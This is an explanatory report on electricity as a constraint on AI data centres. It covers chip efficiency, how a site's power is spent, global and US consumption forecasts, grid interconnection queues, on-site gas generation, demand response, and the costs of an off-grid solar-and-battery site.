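# Energy as a Limit on Large-Scale Computing

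## The energy needed to build and to run a computer

Large-scale computing takes place in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers (computers that do work for other computers over a network) and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Factories use energy to make these machines, which then draw electricity for as long as they run. The amount of computing that can exist therefore depends partly on how much energy people can supply, how soon and at what price.

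Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the energy needs of computing an urgent question for power companies and governments, because AI runs on specialised chips that draw far more power than the processors in ordinary servers. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Engineers and philosophers have also asked how much computing could run on the sunlight that falls on Earth, or on the Sun's entire output.

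### Power, energy and operations per joule

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Physicists measure energy in joules, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity companies use the watt-hour, the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, which equals 3,600 joules. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A ten-watt light bulb uses the same amount in under four minutes.

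Measuring the energy use of data centres requires larger units. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a site that draws 1 GW continuously uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) every hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. Dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 therefore gives the average power in GW.

A site's power capacity is the most power it can draw, and it usually draws much less. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres typically use around 50% of their grid connection, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Their central forecast is that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of grid connections at that rate of use. Readers who see a headline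 about gigawatts of planned data centres can therefore expect twice the actual electricity use, even if developers build every one.

A chip's efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, which is its speed in operations per second divided by its power in watts. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second on sixteen-bit numbers at a power of 700 watts, so it performs roughly 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Training a leading language model, during which the model learns patterns from a vast body of text, takes around 10^26 operations according to Ostrovsky's figures. At the H100's rated efficiency, the chips alone would use 7 × 10^13 joules, or about 20 GWh. Real training runs use several times that, because chips seldom reach their rated speed and the equipment around them also draws power.

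The number of operations per joule keeps rising. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must give off, puts a physical ceiling on efficiency, but present chips are still far from it.

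### Where a gigawatt-hour goes

Epoch AI has also worked out how the power used by a modern AI data centre divides among its parts, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. For every watt that the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that figure by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it again by 1.4, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The product of the three factors is 2.44, so the GPUs use about 41% of the electricity that enters the building.

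Those factors describe a site at peak load. Smith and colleagues simulated cooling systems across the United States and estimated an average PUE of only 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. The table shows how a site uses one gigawatt-hour (1,000 megawatt-hours) under each assumption, with Epoch AI's other two factors unchanged.

| Destination | Megawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.4 | Megawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.145 |
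|---|---|---|
| GPUs, with the memory mounted beside them | 410 | 501 |
| Rest of the server | 217 | 265 |
| Switches and management computers | 88 | 107 |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 286 | 127 |

Much of the disagreement among published breakdowns probably comes from the choice of PUE. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, attributes 50% to 60% of the energy at the largest operators' sites to GPUs, which is well above Epoch AI's 41% but close to the figure in the right-hand column. Brookings puts servers as a whole at about 75% of the electricity in large AI data centres, compared with 77% in the right-hand column. The lower PUE seems the better guide over a full year, though it comes from a model and individual sites will vary.

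Memory has no row of its own because Epoch AI does not report it separately. The GPU figure includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. The rest of the memory is counted with the server. Both kinds are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the circuits must refresh it constantly, and DRAM therefore uses power even when the computer is idle.

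The amount of power that idle servers draw is uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but industry experts told them that the figure could reach 50% in commercial use. When they raised the assumed idle draw to 30% and also assumed busier servers, their 2030 forecast rose by a fifth, to 782 TWh.

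Practically all the electricity a data center uses ends up as waste heat, which the site has to remove. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, one rack of AI servers, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

### Making a machine and running it

All the electricity in the table is operating energy, the energy a machine uses while it runs, including cooling. Embodied energy is the energy used to make the machine, from raw material to finished product. For a memory chip, it includes the electricity used to purify the silicon and run the factory.

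Suppose a server takes 5,000 kilowatt-hours to make and draws one kilowatt on average. After 5,000 hours, or about seven months, running it has used as much energy as making it. Over five years, the working life that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers, running it uses almost nine times as much energy as making it did. The split is much more even if the owner scraps the server after one year or leaves it switched off most of the time.

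Power sources have embodied energy too. The energy payback time is how long a source must run to generate as much energy as was used to make it. A solar panel that took 600 kilowatt-hours to make and yields 400 a year has a payback time of 18 months. A similar measure for money, the levelised cost of electricity, is a source's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output. A plant that costs $60 million to build and run, and delivers a million megawatt-hours, has a levelised cost of $60 per megawatt-hour. Analysts usually discount both future costs and future output, which raises the figure for plants with high upfront costs. Levelised cost does not reflect when the electricity is produced, so a solar farm can have a very low levelised cost even though it produces nothing at midnight, when the computers are running.

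### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimates in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh that year, 17% more than the year before, while overall electricity demand grew 3%. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

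Data centres' annual consumption of 485 TWh equals an average draw of 55 GW. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), citing the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that their combined capacity is now 120 GW. Capacity again far exceeds use, although the capacity figure is more recent than the consumption figure.

AI's share of data-centre consumption can be inferred from IEA projections. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), shows consumption at AI-optimised data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030 while conventional consumption rises by 40%. The IEA expects total consumption to reach 950 TWh by 2030. If AI-optimised sites used x TWh of the 485 TWh total in 2025, then 3x + 1.4(485 − x) = 950, so x is about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total. The growth rates are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 150 to 195 TWh.

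A separate estimate based on chip sales is reasonably consistent with the 170 TWh, which corresponds to an average of 19 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, added an allowance for overhead, and found that running all of them would take about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The average should be lower than this because the stock of chips grew throughout the year and few of them run at full power all the time.

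AI-focused data centres increased their electricity consumption by 50% in 2025. The IEA projects that their consumption will triple in five years, which requires growth of only about 25% a year, so it assumes a marked slowdown. Its projection for all data centres in 2030 has changed little. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, projected 945 TWh, and the new *Outlook* projects 1,000 TWh, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

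Forecasts for the United States are less settled. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use between 521 and 843 TWh in 2030. Their central figure of 649 TWh is more than two thirds of the 950 TWh the IEA forecasts for the whole world, whereas the American share today is closer to half. At least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong. Smith and colleagues start from projected chip shipments and do not model a shortage of grid power, while the IEA lowers its forecast to allow for bottlenecks. The 649 TWh figure is therefore better read as the electricity the projected chips would use if enough power were available.

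Total consumption keeps rising even though each task needs less energy. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten annually in recent years, far more than the 40% gain from hardware alone, because software has also improved. But newer uses, such as generating video or running agents on long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. The power needed to train the leading models has also doubled every year, according to Epoch AI.

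### The supply of sunlight

How far computing could grow depends on how much energy is available, and sunlight is by far the largest flow. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. At Earth's distance, 1,361 watts pass through each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 174,000 terawatts. That is less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but about 50,000 times the average power of all the electricity people use.

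Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, a quarter of its direct intensity, because the surface of a sphere is four times the area of its disc. Clouds and air reflect or absorb much of that. A desert with clear skies and a high sun receives around 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and over the seasons. Panels that convert 20% of it yield 50 watts per square metre, so one continuous gigawatt needs 20 square kilometres of panels. All the data centres of 2025 would have needed about 1,100 square kilometres, a square 33 kilometres on a side, before allowing for gaps between rows or storage losses.

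### What it means for energy to be a constraint

A binding constraint is the input that limits output, so that adding more of any other input would not raise output. If a site has 100,000 AI chips but its grid connection can run only 60,000 of them, power is the binding constraint. Another megawatt would let the site do more computing, but more chips would not. If the utility enlarges the connection enough to run every chip, chips become the binding constraint and more power would add no computing.

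Power is one of several constraints on the industry as a whole. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last at least through the end of 2027, and its *Outlook* lists advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main bottlenecks. Electricity may well be the limiting factor at one site and memory at another.

The statement that computing is "running out of energy" can also mean four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. The literal meaning is that energy is physically scarce, so that the amount required does not exist, whatever anyone offers to pay. This is not true today, since data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, and that electricity is itself a tiny fraction of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Physical scarcity becomes a serious possibility only for computing on a vastly larger scale.

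Abundant energy can still be too expensive. Whether it is worth using depends on how its price per megawatt-hour compares with the value of the computing it makes possible. AI companies can afford high energy prices because, as Ostrovsky points out, energy costs little compared with the hardware.

A third possibility is that the power exists and the buyer can afford it, but the lines, transformers and permits take years. Infobae cites an IEA count of more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting for grid connections worldwide. The count includes power plants and storage as well as large consumers, so it is evidence of slow grids but very weak evidence of a lack of energy. A queue is also a poor measure of future demand. Asianet Newsable reports that demand from planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak load the local grids can support, and the IEA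 does not expect developers to build them all.

A site with access to cheap power may still not open because residents or regulators object to its effect on bills, air or land. The IEA describes communities opposing data centres on these grounds. Generating power on site to avoid waiting for the grid can make such conflicts worse. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found spikes of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates respiratory disease, in the surrounding neighbourhoods.

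## The American grid and the AI data centres waiting for power

Many builders of American data centres say that electricity now determines how fast they can expand. The 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing.

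### Why electricity looks like the limit

CSIS bases its claim mainly on waiting times. Developers now care more about how quickly a site can get electricity ("speed-to-power") than about the price of power or access to land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait can last seven years. CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run chips they already owned. Idle chips would be the clearest sign that power is the binding constraint, but CSIS does not say how many there were.

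Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that power will limit every future data centre. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy.

The country's power plants have also become less dependable as a group. Their combined capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but utilities cannot rely on all of it when demand is highest, so they count only part of each type of plant's capacity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest American grid, counts 95% of nuclear capacity and 84% of coal capacity, but only 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. A utility that closes 1 GW of coal plants therefore needs about 6.5 GW of solar to replace them at peak demand. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had stagnated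 since 2010 and may have fallen. It concludes that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

Many commentators also compare America with China, whose power supply has far overtaken America's almost flat supply. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) reports that Huang has used this contrast to argue that China will win the AI race.

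### How a data centre gets connected

A developer who wants several hundred megawatts from the grid first applies to the local utility. Engineers then run a system impact study, which simulates the flow of power at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out the upgrade it needs and the cost. A developer who accepts the price moves on to a second study, which determines how to connect the site physically and produces a second bill. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement, and the utility starts the upgrades.

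The list of projects going through this process is called the interconnection queue. Operators generally take requests in order of arrival and have traditionally charged little to enter, so developers file requests for projects that have no customers yet, or file the same project in several places. When one of them withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies of projects further back, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Works in Progress describes a wind farm that was already running when such a restudy raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million.

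The best-known waiting times for a grid connection are for power plants. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue. Delays to plants can also delay data centres, because a utility that is short of supply cannot take on a large new customer until new plants start up.

The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid held 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier, according to the American Public Power Association, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most of those plants will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025. Plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That is down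 from 5.5 years and about the same as in 2023.

Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying power plants and large customers together, which it says would cut the process from two years to one, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. A trade group for data centres fears the combined process would take longer. Either way, the utility must still buy and install equipment, and the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid take more than three years to arrive, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*.

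A typical data centre takes only 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* gives about four years for a large gas plant and more than ten for an average overhead transmission line. A developer can therefore finish a building years before the grid is ready to serve it, even if nobody makes a mistake.

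### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI accepts that these obstacles exist but expects them to delay construction by months, not years. Its main reason is that AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power they use, so companies can afford to pay well above the normal price to get electricity sooner.

At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a site that draws 1 GW all year costs $526 million. Epoch AI uses a round figure of $30 billion for the cost of building a gigawatt of data centre. Treating all of that as hardware that lasts five years gives a hardware cost of $6 billion a year before interest. That is about eleven times the cost of electricity, which is close to Epoch AI's ratio.

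| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity, per year | Hardware, per year | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $6 billion | $6.53 billion | |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | $6 billion | $7.05 billion | 8% |
| $180 | $1.58 billion | $6 billion | $7.58 billion | 16% |

Doubling the price of power raises the total cost by only 8%, but waiting for power costs far more. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that each year a site has its hardware but no power costs between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt, or at least $8.4 billion for a gigawatt. On these figures, a company would do better to pay ten times the usual price for a year's electricity than to leave its chips idle for that year.

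The calculation shows that AI companies can afford electricity, but it does not fully answer CSIS's argument, which is about time. The queue runs in order of arrival, so even a company willing to pay triple for power cannot buy a place at the front. This is why Works in Progress wants grid operators to auction fast-track places. Until they do, wealth helps a company only if the company can buy a way around the queue.

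### Gas plants beside the data centre

The most popular way around the wait for grid power is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that manufacturers could supply enough of them. GE Vernova planned to build 24 GW of gas turbines a year by 2028 and Siemens more than 30 GW, so the two would make over 200 GW by 2030.

However, manufacturers sell those turbines worldwide, and American buyers provide 20% to 40% of the large manufacturers' revenue. At that share, American buyers would get 40 to 80 GW, and planners would count on about 80% of it, or 32 to 64 GW, at peak demand. Some of that would go to ordinary utilities. Epoch AI responds that AI companies could outbid other customers and pay manufacturers to expand.

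Much of this has since happened. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. New buyers of large turbines now have to wait until after 2030, so many have turned to reciprocating engines, which work like lorry engines and which utilities seldom want. The number of manufacturers that have won large off-grid orders from data centres has risen from 12 to 22 in the past year. OpenAI is about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Texas that runs on more than five hundred reciprocating engines and has no grid connection.

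A power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion. By Nieboer's estimate of the cost of idle hardware, the plant pays for itself if it gets the site running four to seven months sooner. Holbrook and colleagues claim a much quicker return, about 20 days, because they assume that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $100 billion a year. That figure depends on today's prices for AI services and on customers buying everything the site can produce, but the investment makes sense without it.

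Few of these plants are running yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply about 3 GW of American computing capacity by the end of 2026, compared with 75 GW of orders. BloombergNEF, a research firm, counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas projects in July but found only a small share under construction, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. The firms count different things, but both show that ordering generating equipment is much easier than getting it to power a data centre.

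Air pollution permits are one reason. Under federal rules, many gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must pass a full review, which can take years. A plant whose engines emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach that threshold at about 259 megawatts if it ran all year. A one-gigawatt plant would emit almost four times that much.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico planned for the software company Oracle, has had problems with both its permits and its gas supply. Its developers split the power supply into two plants and promised to keep each just under 250 tons. State officials replied that they could not enforce limits so close to that threshold, and the developers lowered them slightly. After about 7,155 public comments, the developers withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from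 gas without burning it. The state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceedings in August. The pipeline was due to bring gas to the site that month, but Holbrook and colleagues now expect it in April or May 2027.

Even after a power plant is finished, rapid changes in the power AI chips draw can cause problems. At xAI's Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings can wear out turbine shafts, and xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth them. On a public grid, thousands of other machines would help to absorb the swings.

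Epoch AI also counts on solar power, including off-grid sites with batteries, for about 40 GW over five years. It hopes existing power plants can help sooner.

### Using the grid when it has power to spare

Utilities build a grid for the highest demand of the year, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data centre could run on this spare capacity if it could cut its consumption when the grid is short of power, a practice called demand response.

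Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand the American grid could serve in this way without new power plants. According to Dean Ball's summary in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the grid could serve 76 GW if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, and 98 GW if they cut it by 0.5%. Epoch AI gives 126 GW for a cut of 1%.

The estimate limits total demand to the highest level the grid already serves. If a grid has a peak of 100 GW and new data centres draw a constant 10 GW, total demand exceeds the limit only in the hours when everyone else uses more than 90 GW. In those hours, the data centres must cut their use by the excess. The percentage is the sum of these cuts divided by what the data centres would otherwise have used in the year. Adding more data centres makes demand reach the limit more often, so each extra gigawatt requires deeper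 cuts.

A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. In practice, the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, reducing the load by about a quarter on average during those hours.

This also explains why CSIS can say that America has no spare capacity while Norris and colleagues find 76 GW of it. CSIS considers only the worst hour of the year, whereas Norris and colleagues count the capacity left over in all the other hours. CSIS is right about a data centre that requires full power at all times. But the 76 GW is a national estimate, so it cannot show whether the lines near a particular site could carry more power, and Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried demand response at anything close to 100 GW.

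Operators have been slow to take part because the usual reward is a discount on the electricity bill. If our 1 GW site cut its annual use by 0.25%, it would save about $1.3 million, but the hardware it left idle costs about $15 million over the same hours. Ball proposes that utilities offer a faster connection instead. By Nieboer's figures, connecting a finished gigawatt site one month sooner is worth at least $700 million, so almost any operator should accept.

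Such deals are starting to appear, but their terms are contentious. Google has agreed to flexible use in Indiana and Tennessee. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that some data centres may have to accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. PJM suggested letting data centres avoid certain charges if they volunteered to cut back first in an emergency, and forcing them to cut back if too few volunteered. Technology companies objected to being treated worse than existing customers, and utilities argued that PJM had no authority to impose such treatment.

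### Forecasts and the risk of building too much

Whether all these measures would be enough depends on how much power data centres will need, and forecasts have risen quickly. In August 2025, EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, published *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with analysis by Epoch AI. It put American AI capacity at 5 GW and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's own assessment that December assumed 100 GW, which Epoch AI considered aggressive. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) now forecasts that companies will add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030. That total includes data centres that do not serve AI, but it leaves a smaller margin of supply over demand than Epoch AI's assessment did.

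Forecasters also disagree with one another. Rystad Energy expects about 177 GW of installed data-centre capacity by the end of 2029. BloombergNEF expects 194 GW in 2035, even after raising its forecast by 83% in seven months. At the 50% rate of use that Smith and colleagues consider typical, Rystad's 177 GW would consume about 775 TWh a year, which is within the range Smith and colleagues give for 2030.

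Developers have asked utilities for 1,066 GW of connections, far more than any of these forecasts and equal to 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the requested capacity. Many developers drop their requests once they have to put up money. At Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to 11 GW after it began requiring financial guarantees. AEP Ohio's queue dropped from 30 GW to 13 GW when it tightened its rules.

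Some critics think even the more cautious forecasts will lead utilities to build too much. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. He expects a similar bubble now, with hundreds of billions of dollars at risk, because AI is becoming more efficient so quickly and nobody knows how much people will pay for it.

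An older example comes from the Pacific Northwest, where electricity demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades and planners assumed that it would continue to do so. A public power agency in Washington State began five nuclear plants, finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and some customers are still paying for the unfinished ones.

Part of Lovins's case is now out of date. He wrote in May 2025 that the growth in electricity demand from AI barely showed in national figures and that AI used about 11% of data centres' electricity worldwide. The IEA's later figures imply a share of roughly a third for that year. Efficiency has improved as he predicted, but companies have used the savings to run more and larger models. His financial warning is harder to dismiss. A power plant lasts for decades, while AI servers last about five years, so a region could be short of electricity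 in 2027 and have too much in 2035.

Utilities are trying to make developers bear this risk. Virginia will require 14-year commitments from January 2027 and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a gigawatt site. Nieboer compared ten utilities' terms for large customers and found that eight charge customers for 70% to 90% of the power they order, whether or not they use it, for 10 to 20 years. If these rules work, they will protect household bills and clear speculative projects from the queue. They will also push some serious developers to build their own plants, since they would be paying for decades of power either way.

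### What happened in 2026

Many projects ran late this year, but the delays were less severe than some headlines suggested. In February the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be delayed. Axios reported that as much as 11 GW showed no sign of construction, and Latitude Media reported in *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* that only 5 GW was being built. By the spring, news outlets were repeating a stronger claim, that half of America's 2026 capacity would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace this claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April and urge analysts to check the filings for each project instead.

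Delays are also normal in this industry. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centres due to open within a year have opened on time, and Sightline found that 26% of projects were late in 2025. If half are late in 2026, the rate of delays will have roughly doubled.

Electricity is only one cause of these delays. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also points to local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. It expects political resistance to matter much less, and estimates that the permit pause promised by the incoming governor of Texas would delay about 3 GW. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, cites a much larger estimate, that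 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risks after November's elections. The two figures may be compatible, because Rystad had already assumed that about 180 of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030 would not open by then.

The best evidence of an actual shortage comes from PJM's region. Each year PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available in a future year. In July 2026 the price reached its legal maximum for the third time in a row, and PJM still fell 6.8 GW short of its target. In January the Trump administration and 13 governors had urged PJM to hold a special auction for new plants by September, but PJM still had no date for it in late October, according to mestes in *Anatomy of a Delay*. The Texas grid operator stopped approving large new connections in August.

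Yet the largest technology companies could spend $700 billion this year, mostly on data centres, and they are still signing contracts for more. So far, Epoch AI's forecast of months rather than years seems about right for companies that can pay for their own power plants. Even at Project Jupiter, the gas supply has been delayed by about eight months. CSIS's account is more accurate for companies that can only wait for grid power.

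### Chips, memory and the comparison with China

Electricity cannot be the binding constraint for the whole industry if there are too few chips to use it. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory until at least the end of 2027, which suggests that chips will be scarce. But BloombergNEF finds that manufacturers are making more than enough chips to meet demand. The two may differ because BloombergNEF's forecast runs to 2035 and allows for many data centres never opening.

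The comparison with China also depends on the supply of chips and on why America built so few power plants. Epoch AI argues that American electricity supply stayed flat because demand did. Prices hardly changed after inflation for twenty years, as one would expect if Americans had all the power they wanted. When investors did expect demand to grow, they built quickly, adding more than 220 GW of generating capacity between 2001 and 2005. This is encouraging evidence that America can build quickly, although it was also the period of overbuilding that Lovins warns about.

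China can still build power plants faster than the United States can. But its AI companies have fewer and worse chips than their American rivals, so extra electricity would do little for them at present. If they could get enough good chips, China's speed in building power plants would become a much greater advantage.

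## A data centre run on its own solar panels

Most companies that generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection do so by burning gas. An off-grid data centre could in principle run on solar panels and batteries alone instead. It would need enough panels for the shortest days of the year and enough batteries to last the night.

### Sizing a 100 MW site

Suppose a data centre in the deserts of the American Southwest draws a constant 100 MW, including cooling, and so uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Manufacturers rate panels by their output in full sun. At such a site, one kilowatt of panels on mounts that follow the sun might yield 8.5 kilowatt-hours on an ordinary June day and 4.5 on an ordinary December day. These round figures average 6.5 kilowatt-hours a day, close to the 6.8 that S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes for West Texas.

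In December the panels can power the computers directly for about nine hours a day, and batteries must supply the other fifteen. Batteries return about 90% of the energy put into them, so delivering 1,500 MWh at night takes 1,667 MWh of charging by day.

| | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of direct solar power | 12 | 9 |
| Energy straight from the panels | 1,200 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Energy from the batteries | 1,200 MWh | 1,500 MWh |
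| Generation needed, with battery losses | 2,533 MWh | 2,567 MWh |
| Daily yield per kilowatt of panels | 8.5 kWh | 4.5 kWh |
| Panels needed | 298 MW | 570 MW |

A site with enough panels for December wastes almost half of their output in June.

The batteries must still deliver 1,500 MWh a night when they are old. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues calculate in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* that batteries in this kind of system lose 11% of their capacity on average before the owner replaces them after 13 years. Eighteen hours of storage, or 1,800 MWh, leaves room for that loss.

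Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt, so the solar farm needs about 2,400 acres, or 9.6 square kilometres. The panels would cover only about 3 square kilometres of that. Most of the rest is space between the rows, which keeps them from shading one another.

Even a desert has cloudy days, so the site also needs 100 MW of generators or some other backup. If the generators supply 1% of the year's electricity, they run for the equivalent of 88 hours at full power.

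In March 2026 S&P Global put the installed price of solar at $1,118 per kilowatt and that of a ten-hour battery at $2,103 per kilowatt, or about $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. At those prices the panels cost $637 million and the batteries $379 million. Repayments come to about $100 million a year at 7% interest, with the panels paid off over 25 years and the batteries over 13. The electricity then costs $114 per megawatt-hour before maintenance and backup.

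Newkirk and colleagues' own designs are larger relative to their load because they have no generators. One in southern California has 515 MW of panels and 1,536 MWh of batteries to run 75,000 GPUs. Its load peaks at 99.6 MW but averages about 75 MW, so it has almost seven times as much panel capacity as average load, and enough storage to run at that load for 20 hours. A design for eastern Colorado, which has to keep the computers running 99% of the time, needs panel capacity of about nine times the average load and 26 hours of storage.

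### Stored power or idle chips

The batteries keep the chips running after dark. If chips were cheap enough, the owner could leave out the batteries, buy more chips and run them only while the sun shone.

Let c be the capital cost of one kilowatt of computing equipment for one hour, which the owner pays whether or not the equipment runs. A kilowatt-hour costs d straight from the panels and s from the batteries, and the panels supply direct power for h hours a day. At a site that runs around the clock, an hour of computing costs

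c + [h·d + (24 − h)·s] / 24

At a site that runs only in daylight, h hours of work have to pay for 24 hours of equipment, so an hour of computing costs

24c / h + d

The two costs are equal when

c = h(s − d) / 24

If the equipment costs more per hour than this, the batteries are worth buying.

In the 100 MW design, h averages 10.5 over the year. Power costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour straight from the panels and about 16 cents from the batteries, so the break-even equipment cost is a little over 4 cents an hour per kilowatt. At Epoch AI's round figure of $30,000 per kilowatt, AI hardware costs about 84 cents an hour over five years at 7% interest, roughly twenty times as much. Computing only in daylight would therefore cost about twice as much per hour of work as computing around the clock. Switching the equipment off every night would make sense only if it cost about $1,500 per kilowatt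 or less.

An owner who has already paid for the chips gains by running them at night whenever the work earns more than the stored power costs. Newkirk and colleagues use a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100, which draws about a kilowatt with its share of the server and cooling. That rent would have to fall by more than 90% before stored power at 16 cents a kilowatt-hour made the chip unprofitable to run at night.

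### The case for solar and batteries alone

Casey Handmer, founder of the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, argued in 2024 that AI data centres should leave the grid and run on solar power and batteries. He would run a plant that makes cheap fuel from sunlight only by day, because storage would cost too much. But a data centre costs about $50 per watt by his estimate and has to run nearly all the time to pay for itself. He put the cost of a round-the-clock solar supply at less than $4 per watt. The owner could then add panels and batteries to cover bad weather until adding more would cost more than the extra running time earned.

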